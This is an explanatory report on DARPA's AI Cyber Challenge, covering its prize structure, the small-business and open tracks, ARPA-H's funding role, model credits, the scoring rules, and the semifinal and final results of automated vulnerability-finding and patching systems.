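# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: its structure, its partners and the role of ARPA-H

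## Purpose, tracks and prizes, August 2023 to March 2024

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition in computer security. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built AI systems that search programs for security flaws and repair what they find. The organisers strictly prohibited human interaction during scored rounds, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. The semifinal took place in August 2024 and the final in August 2025, and DARPA announced both results at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants, seven of whom reached the final. The prizes totalled $29.5 million.

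### Why open-source code

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash the program, read private data or take over the machine. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and a good patch leaves the rest of the program working as before. Specialists have traditionally found and patched vulnerabilities by hand, work that DARPA's *CGC* page, on an earlier contest, calls "effectively artisanal". A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is software that finds and patches vulnerabilities by itself. It can show that a flaw exists by producing a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw.

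To score such systems, the organisers needed programs whose flaws they already knew. They prepared challenge projects, which are copies of real open-source programs, and planted most of the flaws themselves. DARPA calls these planted vulnerabilities "synthetic". The copies could also contain real vulnerabilities that were already in the original code, and the systems were free to find those too.

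Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers write much of it, and companies build products on it. One example is SQLite, a database engine that DARPA says runs in billions of devices and applications. When it launched the contest, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those in phones, cars, electrical grids and manufacturing plants. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) state that most of the code running on US critical infrastructure, including electricity and telecommunications, is open source.

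That dependence was the argument for choosing open-source software. A flaw in a shared program exposes everyone who uses it, and one repair can protect them all. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, alluded to the benefit of shared repairs at the launch, telling reporters he expected that "a rising tide lifts all boats" (FedScoop, *White House launches AI cyber challenge*). The people who maintain the code rarely have the means to check it thoroughly. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, calls open source a "drastically underfunded" form of infrastructure and sees in that both a practical target for AI research and an opportunity.

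In Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity*, an unnamed administration official said that criminals and spies were also trying to use AI to find vulnerabilities faster, and that the contest should draw a larger community of defenders into using it. Perri Adams, then DARPA's programme manager for the contest, said in the same article that she wanted systems that could defend any kind of software, from commercial products to life-saving medical devices.

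DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The competing machines attacked and defended custom-made programs on DECREE, a test platform that DARPA (2014) described as incompatible with any other software in the world. AIxCC gave its systems real open-source programs in C and Java to work on, and supplied large language models, which Zhang and colleagues note were unavailable to the earlier contestants.

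### The plan of August 2023

DARPA and the White House announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to offer the teams their technology and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, agreed to advise the challenge, and the White House said OpenSSF would also help put the winning code to use. DEF CON was to host both competitions, and Black Hat was to host some side events. DARPA's counterpart in the health department, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), joined as a partner in March 2024, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA had already fixed the tracks and prizes by then.

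The launch plan gave teams two ways to enter. For the Funded Track, DARPA would choose up to seven small businesses from proposals to a solicitation under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which federal agencies pay small companies to do research and development. Each company chosen would get $1 million to help it compete in the opening phase. All other teams would register for the Open Track and fund themselves. The Cyber Grand Challenge had used a similar arrangement, in which most teams funded themselves and DARPA partly supported an invited group. The White House justified the money for small firms as a way to achieve broad participation and "a level playing field".

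Teams in both tracks would then go through the same stages. Up to 20 teams would advance from a qualifying event in spring 2024 to the semifinal at DEF CON that August. Up to five would win money there and go on to the final at DEF CON 2025, where the top three would win more.

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) gave the prize total as $18.5 million. Nextgov's *DARPA’s massive defensive AI challenge begins in December* (2023) reported that each finalist would receive $2 million, which makes $10 million for five. The remaining $8.5 million was for the final, with $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. A further $7 million was for small businesses, so DARPA had committed $25.5 million from the first day.

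### The rewrite of December 2023

DARPA never made an award under the Funded Track. DARPA's *AIxCC News (9-1-23)* (2023) extended the deadline for proposals from 19 September 2023 to 3 October, and later in October DARPA reopened the solicitation until 9 November. DARPA's *AIxCC News (10-26-23)* (2023) explained that firms that had already applied could keep their proposals or submit revised ones. The delay also pushed back registration for the Open Track from 1 November to 1 December, and finally to 13 December. For that last date, DARPA's official schedule (2024) lists "SBIR Solicitation Cancelled" and the opening of a new Small Business Track.

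The new track would still give up to seven small businesses $1 million each, but as a prize for those whose written concepts for a cyber reasoning system were judged best. In *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), DARPA urged firms that had applied for the Funded Track to enter again and told them they could reuse their material.

DARPA gave no reason for dropping the research contracts in that announcement, in the rules or in the published schedule. It said only that the new track was meant to "empower innovation" and enable small businesses to compete, which had also been the purpose of the old one. Speed is a plausible motive, though this is an inference. Nearly three months had passed since the original SBIR deadline without an award, whereas the white-paper contest closed on 15 January 2024 and had its winners eight weeks later, in time for the contest's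 official start on 29 March. Recipients also had to do less for a prize. The SBIR application came with a template for milestones, the stages of work a contractor would have to complete, while the white-paper prize paid for a document the firm had already written.

DARPA did give reasons for its other large change, which merged the qualifying event and the semifinal into one competition at DEF CON in August 2024. The merger was meant "to enable broad participation" and to give teams time to develop the best system they could, and they would now have from March to July to build. It also removed the cut to 20 teams, which allowed DARPA to receive nearly 40 systems (DARPA, 2024) for the semifinal, about twice as many as the first plan would have allowed.

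The number of places in the final rose from five to seven. Two more semifinal prizes of $2 million each added $4 million to the original $18.5 million. The advertised total rose to $29.5 million because it now also counted the $7 million for small businesses as prize money. DARPA had already promised that $7 million in August under another name, so only $4 million of the $11 million increase was new.

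### Who could enter and who could be paid

DARPA ran AIxCC under the *Prize competitions* section of the U.S. Code, which lets any federal agency award prizes to stimulate innovation that could advance its mission. An agency may announce a prize, or later increase it, only once the full amount has been appropriated or committed in writing by another source. It may accept money from other agencies, which is how a partner such as ARPA-H could contribute. It may not take an interest in a contestant's intellectual property without their written consent. DARPA wanted the finalists' systems to become public, so it made their release as open-source software a condition of the semifinal and final prizes.

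A team could be one person, a university, a company or a loose group. Members could be of any nationality, but at least one had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, as did the team's administrative contact. Registration was free. Open Track teams submitted a five-page paper on their technical plan. DARPA checked the paper for completeness but did not score it.

The conditions for receiving money were narrower. Under the statute, a company that wins cash must be incorporated in the United States and have its main place of business there, and an individual winner must be a US citizen or permanent resident. This difference mattered for international teams. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, while Theori, which came third, had members in the United States and South Korea. DARPA would pay only a team's primary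 contact or organisation and took no responsibility for distributing the money to the other members.

Government bodies could not compete, nor could DARPA's staff, its support contractors or their households. Collaborators, meaning organisations that had signed a cooperative research agreement with DARPA to support or advise AIxCC, were also barred, as were employees acting for them. This excluded the companies that supplied the models used in the contest.

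### The white-paper contest

To try for one of the seven $1 million prizes, a firm had to be a US company within the federal size limit for a small research business, or agree to register as one. It submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of at most 20 pages. DARPA set these weights for the judges:

| Part of the submission | Weight |
|---|---|
| Abstract | 10% |
| Justification of feasibility | 35% |
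| Technical approach | 35% |
| Open-source strategy | 10% |
| Quality and completeness | 10% |

No firm needed working software to win, but feasibility counted as much as the technical plan. DARPA encouraged applicants to show feasibility with past work and research results, which must have favoured groups with a record in the field. The open-source strategy had to name a licence and identify any parts of the system the firm would keep private. A firm could take the $1 million without publishing its code, because the release requirement began with the semifinal prize.

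The judges were government specialists from bodies such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, the office of the defence under secretary for research and engineering, and ARPA-H. On 11 March 2024 DARPA (2024) named the seven winners:

- Shellphish, entered by Shellphish Support Syndicate
- Trail of Bits
- Zellic
- Lacrosse, entered by Smart Information Flow Technologies
- 42-b3yond-6ug, entered by Net Shield LLC
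- VERSATIL, entered by GrammaTech
- PANACEA

In practice, some of the small business track's money went to university research groups that had a qualifying firm to apply for them. Zhang and colleagues class both Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug as academic teams, so each had entered the track through a company. GrammaTech worked with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Virginia.

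Firms that lost moved automatically into the Open Track, where their white paper counted as the registration paper. After that, a team's track made almost no difference. DARPA ranked every system in the semifinal and the final by the same technical criteria and gave both tracks equal access to the partners' resources. The small-business winners also received the $1 million, invitations to some additional events and a virtual site visit where they could show DARPA their technology. To reach the final, any team had to place in the top seven and outperform a baseline of the best publicly available tools, so DARPA did not have to fill all seven places.

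### What each route paid

It did fill them, and four of the seven finalists came from the Small Business Track: Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug. The other three, Team Atlanta, Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, came through the Open Track. The table adds the final prizes, which DARPA announced in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), to each team's earlier winnings. It leaves out a further $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H later offered for putting the systems to use.

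| Team | Track | White paper ($m) | Semifinal ($m) | Final ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Open | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Trail of Bits | Small Business | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Theori | Open | – | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shellphish | Small Business | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Lacrosse | Small Business | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Small Business | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Open | – | 2 | – | 2 |
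| Zellic | Small Business | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| VERSATIL | Small Business | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| PANACEA | Small Business | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **All teams** | | **7** | **14** | **8.5** | **29.5** |

Trail of Bits finished second but earned as much as the winner, because its $1 million white-paper prize made up the difference between first and second place. Teams won $21 million of the $29.5 million in prizes before the final began, for white papers or semifinal results. Even the last-place finalist received at least $2 million, which may have mattered more to a small group than a one-in-seven chance at the top prize.

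Four of the seven winners of the white-paper contest advanced from the semifinal, compared with three of the roughly 35 other teams. The $1 million does not explain all of that difference, because a panel of experts had picked those seven as the most promising applicants, and several would probably have done well without the money. In the final, however, Team Atlanta and Theori, which had received no advance payment from DARPA, took first and third place and won $5.5 million of the $8.5 million on offer.

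## ARPA-H's money and health-care aims, from March 2024

ARPA-H is a research agency in the US Department of Health and Human Services. The government set it up in March 2022 on the model of DARPA, to pay for health research too risky for companies or more traditional funders. It hires programme managers for three to six years at a time. Each picks a problem, chooses teams to work on it and decides after each milestone whether a project continues. Congress has given the agency $1.5 billion a year since 2023, according to ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), its budget request for 2027. ARPA-H joined AIxCC on 21 March 2024, eight days before the contest officially began.

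### Why a health agency joined

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the US health system. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. DARPA (2024) announced the partnership a month later, writing that such attacks often kept patients from receiving care and citing the health department's new investigation of the Change Healthcare attack. Renee Wegrzyn, then ARPA-H's director, said that recent attacks had made the problem more urgent and that off-the-shelf tools "aren't cutting it".

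The announcement came when it did because of the attack, but the two agencies were probably already working together. ARPA-H staff had helped judge the white-paper contest, which closed to entries in January. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2024), also from March, called weak data security one of the most urgent problems in health care and described joint work with "national security partners" on cyber security.

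Jennifer Roberts, who directs ARPA-H's office for resilient systems, said in a podcast after the final, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that hospitals are hard to secure because they run so many kinds of equipment and can rarely switch any of it off. She added that a third of US hospitals were at risk of bankruptcy, so one attack could close them. ARPA-H wrote in 2024 that delays in writing and installing a fix can leave a device vulnerable for more than a year, even when its manufacturer still supports it. Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director at the time, said that failures in transport, water or energy could cascade into hospitals, and she presented the partnership with ARPA-H as a way to broaden the contest.

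ARPA-H promised to advise the organisers on health care so that the contest would address the flaws that matter to hospitals. It also committed $20 million to "reward top performers" and help put the resulting technology into use. Teams would get direct access to the makers and users of medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment.

### Did the $20 million enlarge the prizes?

DARPA announced in March 2024 that the partnership "expands the competition's prize pool" and repeated the claim in the September 2025 podcast. ExecutiveGov (2024), a trade publication, took this to mean that the whole $20 million was extra prize money, which would have raised the total from $29.5 million to $49.5 million.

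The total prize money did not change when ARPA-H joined in March 2024. DARPA had advertised $29.5 million in December 2023, and the contest rules of 29 March 2024 gave the same figure. DARPA's programme page, *AIxCC*, also gives that figure and names ARPA-H as a partner. The top three teams in the final received the $8.5 million that DARPA had promised in August 2023. The only later increase came in August 2025, when the two agencies jointly added $1.4 million for putting the systems to use. Even if ARPA-H paid all of that, it would be only 7% of its $20 million.

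ARPA-H may have paid for some of the existing prizes in DARPA's place. DARPA had to secure the full sum before it advertised the prizes, so a later contribution could have freed DARPA's own money to run the contest, though this is an inference. The rest may have gone to transition, the agencies' word for moving a technology from research into use. ARPA-H also funded Zhang and colleagues' study of the final through a research agreement, but it is unclear whether that money came out of the $20 million.

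The split between prizes and transition is not public. After the final, ARPA-H again gave a single figure for both, and its 2026 budget request describes AIxCC without giving a sum. The commitment equalled about two-thirds of the advertised prizes and little more than 1% of ARPA-H's annual budget. But the claim that it expanded the prize pool is true of the $1.4 million at most.

### One manager for two agencies

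Perri Adams, who created AIxCC, later became a special assistant to DARPA's director, according to DARPA's *Perri Adams*. Andrew Carney took over the contest, but the date is unclear. By the summer of 2025, AFCEA, a military communications association, was describing Carney as the programme manager for both DARPA and ARPA-H.

Before joining ARPA-H in July 2023, Carney worked at DARPA as an adviser and contractor on subjects that included automated program repair, and then at the bank HSBC, according to ARPA-H's *Andrew Carney*. He manages AIxCC as well as ARPA-H's two programmes on hospital cybersecurity, DIGIHEALS and UPGRADE, so a team that did well in AIxCC had an obvious contact for medical work. But his job also includes spreading the technology, and much of the official comment on how well it is spreading comes from him, which makes the results harder to judge.

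### Health-care software in the final

The final drew its scored challenges from 24 open-source programs. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers looked for software critical to infrastructure, especially health care. Three of the 24 programs were made for health care, and the table compares them with the rest, using figures from the same study. The organisers scored only challenges that had a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of a larger program.

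| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Challenges | Planted vulnerabilities | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcm4che | Handles medical images in the standard DICOM format | 105,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dicoogle | Stores and searches medical images | 21,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | Converts health records between formats | 53,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other 21 programs | | about 9.4 million | 45 | 63 | 298 |

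The organisers planted nothing in the medical programs, so a team could score there only by finding a real vulnerability. A proof of vulnerability earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6, with the maximum for immediate submission. Zhang and colleagues mention no separate rate for real vulnerabilities. If the ordinary rates applied, a system that quickly proved and repaired one flaw in dcm4che would have gained up to 8 points, before any bonus for linking the proof to the patch. Such a find could have been valuable, since only 8.7 points separated second place from third.

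Success on these programs also depended on luck, because nobody knew whether they contained a flaw that a system could reach through their single harnesses. A system that found nothing in dicoogle may have missed a flaw, or there may have been none to find. The final therefore could not measure how well the systems cope with medical software, whereas 17 of the other 21 programs contained planted vulnerabilities as known targets. ARPA-H counted 18 real vulnerabilities found in the final and sorted them by programming language. It did not report that any of them was in a medical program, though it would have had good reason to.

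Hospitals had more at stake in the general-purpose software. The final included these widely used libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own products:

- curl, which transfers data over networks
- OpenSSL, which encrypts connections
- libxml2, which reads structured data in the XML format
- Log4j, which keeps logs
- PDFBox and POI, which handle PDF and Microsoft Office files

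Hospitals, like most large organisations, need all of these functions and almost certainly use many of these libraries. The organisers planted 24 of the 63 vulnerabilities in this group, though none in OpenSSL. A system that can repair PDFBox is as useful to a bank as to a hospital, and DARPA could have picked the same libraries without a health agency's advice.

Two other programs were more relevant to medical devices. FreeRTOS is a small operating system for embedded computers, such as those in infusion pumps, and lwIP lets such computers connect to a network. Both were among five challenges that had no harnesses, so the organisers sent them to the teams but did not score them.

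In its 2026 budget request, ARPA-H described the results more generously, telling Congress that the teams had built software to find and fix vulnerabilities "in critical medical infrastructure". That is true of shared libraries that medical systems also depend on, but the final did not test the teams' software on a hospital network or on the internal software of a medical device.

### From source code to medical devices

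ARPA-H's other two programmes deal with hospitals directly, and both are larger than its share of AIxCC. In 2023 ARPA-H announced up to $50 million for six DIGIHEALS contracts to protect individual devices and applications. UPGRADE, announced in 2024 with a budget of more than $50 million, aims to find and repair flaws across all of a hospital's devices. In November 2025 the agency committed up to $43 million of that budget to ten teams, which are listed in its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. They include Trail of Bits and Georgia Tech, which both competed in the AIxCC final, Georgia Tech as part of Team Atlanta.

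Trail of Bits has done the most work in health care. It works with the health department to look for flaws in medical devices, a project that Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called in a 2026 article the biggest success so far in bringing the contest's technology to infrastructure operators. This is probably the UPGRADE work or something close to it. Michael Brown, a principal security engineer at the firm, said in the same article that the project had fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of health-care providers and their suppliers, but he did not say how many.

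Trail of Bits could not simply reuse the contest entry that won it $3 million, so it built an entirely new system for medical devices. AIxCC gave the competing systems source code, the text that programmers write. Medical device software usually comes as binary code, which computers can run but which is much harder for people and language models to read. The contest may still have helped the firm win the work and taught its engineers a good deal.

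Hospitals also need to know that a patch is safe to install. In its 2026 budget request, ARPA-H reports that a DIGIHEALS team found serious flaws in the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor common in hospitals, and then found new flaws introduced by the manufacturer's patches. The AIxCC systems test their patches before submitting them, and Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that critical infrastructure operators spend much of their time with him discussing this feature. These operators run heavily customised equipment and often struggle to test patches themselves.

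### Slow uptake

DARPA has tried to reach these operators through sector coordinating councils, which companies in each critical industry use to deal with the government. Carney presented the teams' progress to the Health Sector Coordinating Council in 2026 and called such meetings an efficient way to get the message out. DARPA has also introduced individual teams to operators and their suppliers.

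Few introductions have led to contracts. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements to look for vulnerabilities with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure operators across all sectors. Some of the companies he approached did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but could not get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far. Better AI would not remove most of these obstacles. A hospital may need the manufacturer's agreement to have a device examined, and neither may want to be the first to try an unfamiliar tool on equipment that keeps patients alive.

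ARPA-H's ability to continue its work depends partly on its budget. The White House has requested $945 million for 2027, 37% less than the agency received for 2026, although Congress rejected the same cut a year earlier. Chun (2026) reported in *ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations* that the agency laid off at least 15 people early in 2026 and had ended a hospital-cybersecurity programme in 2025, but did not name the programme. The April 2026 budget request lists both DIGIHEALS and UPGRADE as work in progress. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* (2026) describes a recent DIGIHEALS drill in which staff at a small hospital restored the network of a 20-bed emergency department in just under 34 minutes after a simulated attack.

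Meanwhile, the teams can help hospitals without asking them, by repairing the small open-source packages that manufacturers routinely build into their devices. These repairs can reach even a manufacturer that never answered Theori's or DARPA's calls. Carney says they have also helped start conversations with companies in particular industries. A hospital benefits only after the manufacturer adopts the repaired version and the hospital installs the update, and both steps can be slow with medical equipment.

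## Model credits, rules and results in the semifinal and final, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could not enter AIxCC because of their cooperative research agreements, a standard form of contract for joint work between a federal agency and an outside organisation. DARPA also barred the four companies from sponsoring a team.

### What the companies gave

For the semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $5,000 in model credits (prepaid use of the company's language models). DARPA says Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. In an earlier announcement, DARPA (2025) listed Microsoft among the companies giving $5,000 per team. The two accounts are consistent if the Azure credits were worth that much.

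For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $50,000 in credits to each of the seven finalists, or $350,000 per company and $1.05 million in all. Microsoft contributed expert advice.

Axios reported that each of the three model companies had given more than $1 million, but by DARPA's figures each gave at most $560,000 across both rounds, even if all 42 entrants received the semifinal credits. The actual amount may be lower, because AIxCC's *Anthropic* page offered the semifinal credits only to "qualifying" teams. Axios may have reported the three companies' combined total for the final as the amount each gave.

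DARPA described the $50,000 grants as support for developing the systems. Each finalist had $150,000 in donated credits to spend on the three companies' models while building and testing. Team Atlanta, the heaviest user of models in the scored final, spent $29,400 on them in that round, so the credits would have paid for about five runs of that size.

### Budgets for the scored rounds

In the semifinal, each system had four hours, three computers and $100 of model use for each challenge project, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*. There were five projects, so a team could spend at most $500 on models.

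In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on Azure computing and $50,000 on models, over about 143 hours and 53 challenges. The model budget was roughly $940 per challenge, more than nine times the semifinal amount per challenge. If a team overspent either budget, its later submissions would not count. Each team also had $100,000 for Azure computing during development.

The organisers paid for the Azure computing in the scored final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), so Microsoft was a supplier to the final as well as an adviser. The organisers also issued the access keys for the models, but DARPA has not said who paid for the use of the models. The donated credits could easily have covered it. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, put the seven teams' total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on models.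 The teams used less than a quarter of their combined model budget and about half of their Azure budget.

### Which models the teams could use

In the semifinal, teams had to send every language model request through a relay server run by the organisers, which connected only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and AzureML, Microsoft's service for hosting models. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) banned models that teams had trained or adapted themselves. DARPA wanted to learn what the collaborators' general-purpose models could do, and to keep the contest fair.

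DARPA lifted the ban for the final, but set conditions. A team needed approval at least seven days before a round and had to run its model on Azure. It had to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and give the organisers access to the training data so that they could reproduce the model. DARPA also ruled out models that worked as a lookup table of known programs and their flaws.

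Few teams used the new freedom. Two fine-tuned an open model, meaning that they trained a freely available model further for their own purpose, but Zhang and colleagues found that only one deployed it. Team Atlanta used a custom version of Llama, Meta's open model, to help generate patches by gathering the code relevant to a repair. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low interest to the cost and uncertainty of fine-tuning and the difficulty of obtaining training data. Writing good prompts for a leading commercial model was a safer use of a team's time.

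Anthropic received about 69% of model spending in the final and OpenAI about 25%, according to Zhang and colleagues, with almost all the rest going to Google. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic's lead is weak evidence of what the other five teams preferred. Theori, for example, spent more than twice as much with OpenAI as with Anthropic. Google had donated as much as each of the other two companies, but Carney's list of each team's three most-used models includes none of Google's.

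### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had first produced its own proof of the flaw. It also had to identify the code change that introduced the flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, requiring this proof disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

In the final, teams could submit patches without proofs. The organisers then tested each patch against every proof of the same flaw, including their own and those from rival teams. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this required a patch to address the cause of a flaw, because one that only filtered out one crashing input would fail against another.

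Preparing programs for the semifinal's custom format had taken a lot of engineering, so for the final the organisers adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source programs (testing them with masses of generated inputs). With only seven teams to support, they also let each team run its own cluster of computers on Azure instead of confining teams to a closed test environment. This gave teams more freedom but made them responsible for keeping the machines running.

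In the semifinal, each planted vulnerability was worth the same however long a system took, and speed was used only to break ties. A multiplier of up to two rewarded systems that handled many types of flaw. For the final, the organizers dropped that multiplier and made points decline with time.

The organisers held three unscored rounds between April and June 2025 to catch problems early, and were still revising the rules at that stage. Under DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), published in March, a second proof of the same flaw counted against a team's accuracy. DARPA removed that penalty on 6 June, less than three weeks before the scored round opened. Teams could then submit each new proof immediately without checking whether it was a duplicate, and the extra proofs gave the organisers more inputs for testing patches.

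### How the final was scored

Forty-eight of the 53 challenges counted towards the score. Sixteen of these were full-scan challenges, in which a system had to search an entire program, as a developer might before releasing a new version. The other 32 were delta-scan challenges, in which the system examined a proposed change to a program and could score only for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Changes containing planted vulnerabilities ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while one change without any planted vulnerabilities exceeded a million lines.

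A system could make four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A code change that removes the flaw and passes the program's tests | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a bug report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement of which submissions and reports concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

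The weights reflect how much work each result saves a developer, so a patch, which offers a solution, counts for more than a proof, which only shows that there is a problem. The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports for assessment, five of them false. The reports were in SARIF, a standard format for warnings from tools that inspect code without running it.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily, from full points at the start of a challenge to half at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through earned 4.5 of its 6 points. A correct bundle added half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to a bug report. A system that immediately proved and patched a flaw, and bundled the two, earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. An incorrect bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained.

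Finally, the organisers multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Suppose a system has earned 20 points on a challenge:

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Points kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.9999 | 20.0 | 0.01% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.9375 | 18.75 | 6% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.8704 | 17.4 | 13% |
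| 1 of 10 | 0.3439 | 6.9 | 66% |

The formula let teams experiment but made blind guessing a losing strategy. It was lenient by the standards of everyday software work, deducting only 6% if five of ten submissions were wrong. A maintainer who had to read all ten would probably mind more than that deduction suggests.

Even so, the accuracy multiplier put Trail of Bits ahead of Theori for second place, a difference of $1.5 million in prize money. Before it was applied, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, against 89% for Trail of Bits, so Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Trail of Bits had suspected that accuracy was decisive before the data came out. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's errors to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, so its system was not uniformly unreliable.

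### Results on planted vulnerabilities

The semifinal used five programs: the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The table gives the combined results of all teams in each round, so a flaw counts as found if at least one system found it. The table excludes the real vulnerabilities that the systems also found in both rounds.

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
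| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities, of which teams found 77% and patched 61%. It later corrected the number to 63. In the corrected announcement, DARPA mistakenly wrote that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted, but 80% of the 54 that teams found. In the semifinal, teams patched 68% of the flaws they found. Most of the progress between the rounds therefore came from finding more flaws, with a smaller improvement in patching those found.

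However, the two rounds differed in difficulty. The finalists had another year to build their systems, newer models and far larger budgets, and they worked on different programs under different rules. The results show that the whole effort had become much more capable, but not how much of the improvement came from better systems.

No single system came close to the combined total of 54. The best, Team Atlanta's, had 43 accepted proofs, some of which may have been for real vulnerabilities. A software project that adopts one system should therefore expect weaker results than the combined figures.

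Simpler tools could also find many of the planted flaws. Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. These included 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules. Six of the seven competing systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to language models.

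The same researchers gave each flaw, with a working proof, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It correctly patched 33 of the 63 over three runs. But experts rejected 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic check, some because they hid the crash without fixing its cause. Passing a program's tests is weak evidence that a repair is right, which is a reason for people to review the contest systems' patches too.

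### The $152 figure

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney defined this as the cost of each successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, not the cost of working through one challenge. DARPA contrasted the figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Even the $152 figure is hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' data imply about 430 accurate submissions that counted towards the score, or around $830 each from the $359,000 total. A cost of $152 would require about 2,360 successes, so DARPA may have included duplicates. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

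The cost of a repair is probably more useful to a software project. DARPA recognized Theori for spending the least per patched vulnerability. Theori spent $31,800 in the final and had 20 patches accepted, or about $1,600 per patch, including everything else its system did. That is less than many bounties, but it leaves out the cost of building the system.

### Why the scores differed

Team Atlanta won with almost 80% more points than Trail of Bits. The table combines the accuracy rates that Carney published with the scores and spending that Zhang and colleagues report.

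| Team | Score | Accurate submissions | Azure ($k) | Models ($k) | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 73.9 | 29.4 | 3.80 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 18.5 | 21.1 | 5.54 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 20.3 | 11.5 | 6.63 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | 54% | 63.2 | 12.2 | 2.04 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 54.9 | 2.9 | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 38.7 | 1.1 | 2.64 |
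| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 7.1 | 0.6 | 1.25 |

Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this does not show that the spending raised their scores. Several systems broke down, and a system that has broken down stops both spending and scoring.

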